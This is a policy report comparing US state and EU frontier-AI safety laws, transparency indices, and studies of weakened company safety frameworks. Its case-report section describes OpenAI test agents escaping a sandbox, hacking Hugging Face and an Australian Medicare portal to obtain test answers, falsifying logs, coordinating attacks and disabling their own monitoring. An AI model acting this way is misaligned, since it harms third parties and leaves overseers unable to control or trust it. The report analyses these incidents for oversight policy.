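DLA Piper notes that the three state laws are very similar in scope and substance, except for Illinois's audits. They use the same computing and revenue thresholds and nearly identical definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents. The EU's Code of Practice covers much of the same ground but is more demanding, and developers report most of the detail to a regulator instead of the public.

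| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | Legal duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Safety framework | Published | Published, "in detail" | Published | Full text to regulator; summary published where necessary |
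| Report on each model | Published by release | Published by release | Published by release, with machine-readable summaries | Full report to regulator by release; summary published where necessary |
| Normal deadline for first incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside check | Not required | Not required | Yearly audit of compliance | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
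| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to run the law, and large developers pay for the office. The office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so New York can ask for more information without passing a new law. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, but the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts.

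Illinois will require a similar statement starting in January 2027. Its main innovation is a required audit, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies as the first such state requirement. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have experience with experts in frontier model safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

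The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, and assesses its internal controls. The audit mainly checks whether the company did what it said it would, so the developer with the vague bioweapons policy could pass. It should still help, because outsiders would otherwise have little way of knowing whether a company had followed its framework.

The EU Code is a voluntary way to comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

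Under the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), signatories normally define measurable tiers for each major risk, based on what a model can do, and explain how they will use the tiers to judge whether the risk is acceptable. They must allow a safety margin for errors such as tests that underestimate a model's abilities. If the risk is not acceptable, they may not proceed until they have reduced it and assessed it again.

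The developer must then justify its decision in a report to the EU's AI Office, explaining why the risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that explanation. It must also supply all the relevant test results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test, so officials can judge whether the developer has interpreted the scores correctly. For its most capable models, it normally has to update the report at least every six months.

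The Code also covers more incidents than the state laws. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, within five days, even if nobody has been hurt. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. These deadlines apply to the first report, and a final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

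From 2 August 2026, the European Commission can demand information or access to a model, or order a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The possible fines are much larger than in the United States. A fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would be €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion.

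### Which instruments these duties use

| Duty | Instrument | Who decides what is safe enough |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Disclosure of practices | The developer |
| Summarise risk assessments for each model | Disclosure of practices and some test results | The developer |
| Report critical safety incidents | Disclosure of outcomes | Nobody; the duty sets no safety level |
| Follow the framework | Management-based rule | The developer |
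| Commission a yearly audit (Illinois) | Check on the disclosure and management duties | The developer, through its framework |
| Justify the risk as acceptable before release (EU) | Management-based rule with elements of a proof requirement | The developer, with scrutiny from the AI Office |

Neither the three state laws nor the Code's ten commitments set a test score, a failure rate or a probability of disaster that a model must not exceed. The figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion define which harms count as catastrophic but don't limit how likely those harms may be. One developer could accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a disaster each year and another only one in a million, and both could comply with SB 53 if they described their risks honestly and followed their frameworks. The limits on car exhaust didn't give carmakers this freedom.

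The EU Code comes closest to requiring proof, because the developer must justify its decision before it puts a model on the market. Unlike a drug company, the developer doesn't have to wait for approval. The AI Office can let a developer acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it has sent an interim one.

The Code might still raise standards over time, because it often requires methods that are at least "state of the art". If one developer finds a better way to test for deception, the others may have to adopt it. This resembles the version of the two-firm game in which the standard takes effect once one firm can comply. But the requirement works this way only if developers can't plausibly deny that the new method is better.

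### How audit duties disappeared and returned

California's legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to hire an independent auditor every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

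Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, then used the California Report's emphasis on transparency to rewrite SB 53, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The legislation tracker LegiPlex summarises a version of SB 53 that required annual independent audits, but the enacted law does not require them. The California Legislature's digest of the bill, as amended by the Assembly on 5 September 2025, lists no audit among the main provisions. Newsom signed the bill less than a month later. SB 53 also applies only to very large models, so Newsom's objection to SB 1047's scope can't fully explain why he accepted one bill and not the other, and SB 53's lighter duties probably mattered more.

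New York's bill followed a similar course. As introduced, it required third-party auditors, but legislators removed that requirement before the final version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The bill they passed in June 2025 still prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations" without "adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, replaced most of the text with California's and dropped the prohibition. They also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's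 *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

Hochul's objection has some merit. If nobody can measure the overall risk from a model, a developer cannot know in advance what a court will consider unreasonable. But courts apply broad standards of reasonable care to many other dangerous activities, and the replacement isn't much more specific about how safe a model must be. It mainly clarifies which documents the developer has to produce.

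Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, made a different argument for flexible transparency rules in July 2025, saying that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because methods for testing models go out of date within months. That is a good reason not to write a particular benchmark into a statute, but a weaker argument against audits, since an auditor can check whether a company followed its current plan even if the plan changes every year. Anthropic already published a framework and system cards, so the law required less new work from it than from a rival that did not. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it fits the pattern of firms supporting rules that they can meet more easily than their competitors.

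Illinois restored the audit requirement in July 2026, though no developer is likely to have completed an audit before July 2028. The Daily Herald reported that when Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, he said the alternative was to let "a handful of actors" evade accountability and push the costs onto ordinary people. He also blamed Congress and the president for not passing similar legislation.

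### Federal commitments and bills

The federal government has since turned to audits too, though without a statute. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies have to choose their auditors before they know the standards.

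Three proposals in Congress, none of which has become law, would go well beyond disclosure. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article from the news site Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model. The effect of this proof requirement would depend on what the regulator accepted as proof.

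The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Liability would give developers a reason to reduce risks that no regulator had thought to measure, although a company may not be able to pay for a catastrophe. The draft would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Such a limit would be easier to write than a safety standard, because researchers can measure a model's capabilities much better than its safety. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

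## Content audits of AI developers' safety reports

AI developers began publishing safety frameworks before any law required it. Anthropic started the practice in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it hoped would lead rivals to compete on safety. The policy sorts models into levels, loosely based on those that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and requires stricter safeguards at higher levels. If Anthropic's models became too capable for its safeguards, it would have to pause training stronger ones until the safeguards caught up.

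Anthropic argued that this gave it a commercial reason to solve safety problems, since solving them would let it build a bigger model. It hoped that if the other leading developers adopted similar policies, competition would push all of them to solve these problems, which it called a "race to the top". The introduction to *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* adds that companies and countries could build on each other's ideas. For this to work, rivals would have to copy the burdensome parts of the policy, above all the promise to stop, which Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

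### How the frameworks spread

Rivals followed Anthropic, at least in publishing a framework. OpenAI released one three months later, and Google DeepMind released one in May 2024, days before an international AI summit in Seoul. There, a larger group of companies promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) lists twelve developers that have published a frontier safety framework. Seven of them published their first version in February 2025, so they were probably responding to the Seoul promise's deadline more than to competition. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no such deadline when they published their early frameworks, which are better evidence that Anthropic's example mattered. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that six other companies that had made the promise,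 including Mistral, had still not published a framework by the end of 2025.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the European Union. A legislature can more easily require a document when the leading companies already publish one.

### Transparency scores from 2023 to 2025

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, checks whether developers disclose 100 kinds of information, such as where they got their training data and how much energy they used. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025.

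Much of the rise in 2024 came from a change in method. In the first year, the researchers scored only what companies had already published. In the second, they asked companies to submit reports, and companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 items. Companies were evidently willing to reveal more when outsiders asked precise questions and published a ranking. But Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

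Disclosure declined less than the fall in the 2025 average suggests. The researchers made several items stricter and added others, so a company could lose points without disclosing less. They also scored four companies for the first time: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without these four, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall. But some companies did disclose less. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

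The five largest US developers in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored in the middle. The three leaders, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, and IBM scored highest with 95. Wan and colleagues suggest that the big developers want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. If so, a public ranking can lead the worst performers to improve without giving anyone much reason to lead.

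A high score is also weak evidence that a company is reducing catastrophic risk. Many items cover topics such as copyright, labour and energy, and a company could disclose all of them while doing nothing about dangerous capabilities.

### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI looked more directly at safety. They scored the twelve frameworks from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8%.

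They also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best provision that any of the twelve had written on each criterion. Suppose one developer scores 80% on audits and 10% on risk thresholds, while another scores 20% and 60%. The developers average 45% and 40%, but a framework that used the better provision on each criterion would average 70%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Best existing provisions combined |
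|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as risk officers and audits | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The median score was only a third of the combined score. Every developer can read its rivals' frameworks, so a strong race to the top should have brought the two close together. Most of the frameworks were less than a year old, and companies might yet borrow more from each other. But immature AI safety techniques can't explain the largest gap, which is in governance. Banks have employed risk officers and internal auditors for decades, and an AI company could do the same without any new science.

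Immature techniques are a better explanation for the low scores in the weakest technical areas. The median score for handling a model that escapes human control was 6%, and most developers described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would use. Every developer scored below 25% on stating, in terms outsiders could verify, how much risk it would accept. On finding previously unlisted kinds of risk, nine developers scored zero and the other three at most 10%.

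These scores measure what companies promise, so a careless company with an ambitious framework would outscore a careful one with a brief framework. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a system card although its draft framework had committed it to sharing test results. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

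On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best provision came from a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues considered the frontier. G42, for example, promised yearly external audits. Smaller developers may have better ideas, but they also risk less by making a strict promise, because their models are further from the point where keeping it would burden them.

### A standard for reporting tests

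Wan and colleagues found that developers tested their main models extensively but often gave too little detail for outsiders to reproduce the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. If the answers were in a model's training data, a high score may only reflect memorization.

To improve safety reports, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed *STREAM*, a standard for describing tests of dangerous capabilities, starting with chemical and biological ones. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Developers who follow the standard explain what each test measures, how they ran it and how the result affected their decisions. It includes a three-page template.

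Suppose a system card says only that a model "showed limited ability on biology tests". Under a standard that required more detail, the developer might report that the model answered 61% of 200 questions correctly with five attempts at each, that experts scored 54%, and that a score of 70% would have triggered stronger safeguards. A reader could then object that the model had already outscored experts and that the 70% threshold was too high.

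STREAM can make safety reports specific and comparable, but it can't compel developers to run tests they have skipped. One of the most informative tests is an uplift trial, which compares how well people perform a dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in for it, with and without the model's help. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that none of the nine companies assessed had run an uplift trial on the flagship model examined.

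### Measuring what companies leave out of their changelogs

Studies that score a framework once can miss later changes to it. Companies often describe a new version in a changelog or blog post, and Zhu measured how much of the change these descriptions include. The study covers 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven developers.

A change counts as material if it affects what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how firm it is, what the company will disclose or what happens as a result. Zhu then asks whether someone who read only the company's account would learn of the change and its direction. If so, the change is "announced". If the account mentions the general subject but not the direction or substance, the change is "partially announced". Otherwise it is "silent". The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient version:

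- strict rate = (silent + partially announced changes) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision illustrates the coding. The old framework's threshold for models that could speed up AI research was progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". The new one says "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The change counts as material because it alters a threshold, and Zhu codes it as a weakening because removing the number and the comparison period makes it harder to show that a model has crossed the threshold. The new text also covers only a model that "has been used" to speed up research, whereas the old one included a model that could do so.

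Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capability levels. Readers could use this to find the right part of the document, but not to learn that this threshold had become vaguer, so Zhu codes the change as partially announced. The whole revision contained 32 material changes: 8 announced, 11 partially announced and 13 silent. The strict rate, which counts both partially announced and silent changes, is 24 ÷ 32, or 75%. The lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is 13 ÷ 32, or 41%.

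Changes at three other companies show the range of codes:

| Company | Earlier commitment | Later version | Company's account | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Keep enabling outside research and government access | Third-party evaluation at its discretion | Twelve items, none of which mentions it | Silent |
| Microsoft | Discuss improvements to the framework every six months | At least every twelve months | "Adjusting the update cadence" | Partially announced |
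| Meta | Do not release a high-risk model | Deploy it if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate | States the change | Announced |

Eight of the twelve revisions came with some account of the changes. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which 134 were partially announced and 118 were silent. The strict rate, which counts both groups, was therefore 64%, and the lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, was 30%. The other four revisions were all xAI's, and Zhu found no published account of any of them.

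Longer explanations of revisions were not noticeably more complete. Only redlines, marked-up copies showing every edit, were reliable. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions, but not for its largest, in February 2026. Its long explanation of that revision omitted or only partially announced 58 of 86 material changes. Zhu proposes a legal requirement to list every material change and its direction. California requires companies to justify changes within 30 days but doesn't require such a list, so a company can comply with a general explanation.

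### Which way the commitments moved

Of the commitments Zhu could trace from one version to the next, 306 changed materially. In 230 of these cases (75%), the company weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. By Zhu's strict measure, 70% of these 230 changes were silent, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If we count those as improvements, weakenings make up slightly less than half of all material changes. Meta alone added 57 commitments in April 2026. The frameworks are therefore getting longer while many of their older commitments get weaker. Zhu also counted a change as a weakening if it strengthened a commitment in some ways and weakened it in others, but leaving out these mixed cases only lowers the 75% to 70%.

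The difference in openness is less certain. On the lenient measure, nearly equal shares of weakenings (33%) and strengthenings (30%) were silent. The gap comes from changes where the company mentioned the general subject without explaining what had changed. Companies may have been deliberately trying to hide bad news, or employees may write more clearly about the new parts they are proud of. Zhu draws no conclusion about intent. Both versions of a framework were usually public, so a determined reader could have compared them.

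The coding also has weaknesses. Zhu designed the rules, held the hypothesis and settled the disputed cases, with help from Anthropic's Claude models, and no other person coded the changes independently. When two other Claude models recoded a sample, they agreed with Zhu on which changes were material, but their agreement on which were announced fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. A review of disputed cases reduced the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, but the strict rate only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate is therefore more dependable, but it treats a vague mention the same as no mention. No comparable study of another industry exists, so nobody knows whether 64% is unusually high.

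### The retreat from pause pledges

The promise to pause was the most important part of Anthropic's original argument, and the company has weakened it twice. The 2023 policy committed Anthropic to pause training or delay release if its safety procedures fell behind. In a new version in October 2024, the company said it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk" if a model needed safeguards that weren't ready. Zhu found no mention of this change in the company's account. In later versions, Anthropic still promised to pause training certain models until stronger security was in place.

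In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the unilateral pledge. It now promises to delay a highly capable model only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, notes that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones.

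That defence is fair, but it undermines the race-to-the-top argument. Anthropic had hoped its example would lead rivals to make the same commitments, but less than three years later it cited their conduct as a reason to loosen its own. The new version partly replaces commitments about what the company will do with commitments to publish more information. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on regular risk reports and external review, and Anthropic (2026) said the revision would make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

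Other developers have moved in the same direction. OpenAI's current framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. Google DeepMind's 2025 revision allowed it to consider how much its model added to the existing risk from competitors' models. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause, and that this encouraged "a collective race to the bottom".

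If two developers each promise to keep a safeguard unless the other goes without it, and one drops it, the other may do so too. Each can then cite the other as its reason for not restoring it. But an unconditional promise also carries a risk, because if the most careful developer pauses alone, less careful ones may overtake it and the world may be no safer. Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they support the option of a joint slowdown, but only if comparable companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time and can verify that the others have stopped. Neither has defined what would trigger a slowdown.

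### Grades for sharing information and for existential safety

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The areas include information sharing and existential safety, which covers a company's strategy for controlling extremely capable AI, its monitoring of models used internally, and its support for safety research.

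| Company | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | B− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | B− | D |
| Meta | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | F |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D− | F |
| Mistral | D− | F |

Every company did better at sharing information than at existential safety, and the gap was widest for the leaders. This would make sense if companies find it easier to publish documents than to solve the underlying problem. The companies that share the most also got the best existential safety grades, but this may not mean that more open companies are safer, because the reviewers relied mainly on public information and the Institute admits that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

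The Institute is also an advocacy group, and the grades partly reflect its views. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the Institute has long called for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Two of the ten information-sharing indicators are whether a company answered the Institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence that the Institute organised in 2025. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights for others to adapt.

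These objections matter more for the exact grades than for the finding on pause pledges, which anyone can check by comparing the frameworks. The index may also influence the companies it grades. Max Tegmark, the Institute's chair, told Axios that its survey, which five of the nine companies answered, was already affecting internal discussions at the companies. Even so, of the eight companies also graded in the December 2025 edition, only Meta's overall grade rose, while four companies' grades fell.

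### A race to publish

Developers have competed, or at least imitated each other, in publishing frameworks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed Anthropic without being legally required to, and the leading companies now publish documents that none of them had before September 2023. But none of these audits observed what happened inside a company, so they can't show whether safety practices improved. Their closest evidence is the content of the companies' promises, and the most demanding promise has become weaker at all four companies named by the Institute's reviewers.

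The frameworks differ between companies and change often, so they are not quite boilerplate either, but they resemble it most where a decision would cost money. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant steps such as a pause. Companies have also tended to remove numbers from their thresholds. In its June 2026 framework, for example, xAI replaced a limit on its models' rate of dishonest answers, which outsiders could have checked against a test result, with a general criterion for acceptable risk.

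### Why nobody can yet isolate the effect of the 2026 laws

Zhu compared revisions made before and after California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The strict silent rate was 60% across three earlier revisions and 67% across five later ones, so there is no sign that the law made companies' accounts more complete. But eight revisions are too few to support a conclusion either way, and three of the five later ones came from companies with no earlier revision in the comparison (Meta, Microsoft and Naver).

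The main problem is the lack of a comparison group like the smaller suppliers in the US water study, and a larger sample wouldn't solve it. SB 53 covers nearly all the leading US developers, and smaller developers are a poor comparison because they have less capable models and fewer resources. New York's and Illinois's laws won't help much, since they will mostly apply to companies that California already regulates. The EU's duties also began five months before SB 53, and companies may have rewritten their frameworks early because they expected both.

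Researchers also have no test for the danger of an AI model comparable to testing water for contamination. They can count new commitments, such as the 57 that Meta added three months after SB 53 took effect, but they can't measure whether Meta's models became less dangerous as a result.

In its changelog, Microsoft said it had moved its framework reviews from every six months to every twelve to align with "regulatory obligations". California and the EU both require a yearly review. One change at one company is limited evidence, but it shows how a legal minimum can give a company a reason to scale back practices that exceed it.

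## Case reports: what AI disclosure revealed and missed

Nobody can yet estimate the average effect of the new AI laws, but we can trace who knew what, and when, in individual incidents. The best documented case from 2026 began with a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI switched off some of its models' safety filters to measure their full hacking ability. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated test environment. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that they escaped through an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. The models had inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to attack another company.

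Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then announced it on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI disclosed its role the following week. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents. OpenAI has said it did not realise it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. By then Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to the FBI, according to a letter to OpenAI from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general.

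The victim therefore knew about the incident before the developer did. SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline starts only when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that monitors its models poorly has longer to report. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they are testing.

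California did not require a report. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, so the only category that might have applied was the one for models that deceive their developers. Some of the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. According to KQED, the law excludes safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running. This is debatable, since the exclusion is for tests designed to provoke deception and OpenAI was testing hacking. But the deception would also have had to materially increase the risk of a catastrophe, and it is unclear whether stealing test answers does that.

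Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that no frontier company's models had met the law's thresholds when it passed, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. New York's and Illinois's laws would probably have missed the breach too, since their definitions are nearly identical.

Senator Scott Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong. In September he told Mission Local that SB 1047, his earlier bill, which was vetoed, would have covered the incident. Wiener was running for Congress and had an interest in being proved right. SB 1047's yearly audits might have led OpenAI to secure its test environment better, but an auditor could easily have missed a flaw that OpenAI's own engineers did not know about.

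OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. Their August report found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a message board that agents were using to communicate, and that 700 had joined the attack. But OpenAI limited the investigation to an 18-day period starting on 26 June, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. The public therefore learned much less about the company's conduct than about the agents' behavior.

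### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

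A duty to monitor would address the most basic failure in July, since OpenAI could not report a breach it had not noticed. But the proposed definition covers only incidents that involve a third party. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI's agents also gained administrator access to critical systems inside the company, and developers would not have to monitor for an incident like that.

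Critics suspected that OpenAI wanted stricter rules to protect its lead, because large companies can absorb the costs more easily than their competitors (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI said that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It could gain from a stricter rule as Whirlpool did with refrigerators.

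The charge is plausible, but it is little help in judging whether the rule is good. If the new duties kept SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, they would exempt start-ups and burden companies just above the threshold most.

OpenAI also paused part of its internal work on an upcoming model, Astra, until it had stronger security controls, and began rewriting its safety framework. Anthropic and Meta reported similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement. This looks a little like unraveling, because once one company admits to such an incident, people start to wonder about companies that have stayed silent. KQED had pointed out in July that silence from Meta and others did not mean they had avoided incidents, and Meta had in fact had one.

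These changes are hard to credit to disclosure alone, because OpenAI was also facing an angry victim, several investigations and the prospect of lawsuits. The Attorneys General of the 15 states had told it to preserve its records and to stop this kind of hacking evaluation until it could run one safely.

SB 53's gaps can be corrected through a yearly review in which the state's technology department recommends updates (Governor of California, 2025). A November 2026 Carnegie report by Scott Singer, Ziosi and others concludes that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

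### Nineteen incidents, most of them months old

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In one of the June cases, an agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026), from the magazine Information Age, reports that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

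| Incident | When it happened | How others learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents hijacked a German website | May | Reuters linked it to OpenAI in early September |
| An agent breached the Medicare portal | June | The Australian government learned in September |
| Agents broke into Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face detected it and announced it on 16 July |
| The 19 published cases | Mostly May or June | OpenAI had published them by 16 October |

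A list of 19 failures is much more than California required, and few companies in any industry publish so many of their own mistakes. On 20 October OpenAI also described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that the company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

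The delays were a drawback of leaving disclosure to the company. The operator of a breached health database needs to know quickly, so that it can fix the vulnerability and find out what the intruder saw. A careful public account four months later helps researchers but does little for the operator. OpenAI may have found some of the cases only when it searched its records after the July breach. In those cases, the delay would reflect poor monitoring more than secrecy, but outsiders can't tell which.

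They also can't tell how complete the list is. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The two counts may use different definitions, and one published case could include several losses of control, so the difference doesn't prove that OpenAI hid 61 incidents. Bonta also accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. He says it answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has tested these claims yet.

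A better disclosure rule would set a separate deadline for each audience. The victim could hear within a day or two, a regulator within a week or two, and the public once the flaw is fixed. SB 53 sets a deadline only for telling the government about the most serious incidents.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The incidents at OpenAI came to light because something had gone wrong, whereas a risk report is supposed to help before that happens. In one such report, Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. METR published its assessment on 20 October in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

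METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. The models' capabilities are rising quickly, so this assessment may soon no longer hold.

METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high. If Anthropic's methods would produce a reassuring report 95% of the time when the risk is low, but also 70% of the time when it is high, such a report should lower the reader's estimate only to about 16%. If the methods would miss a high risk only 5% of the time, a report with the same wording should lower the estimate to about 1%.

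The reviewers had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, since a detailed account of what a monitor misses could help people or models evade it. But even if everything in the public version was true, an outsider who read only that version would have been too confident in the monitoring.

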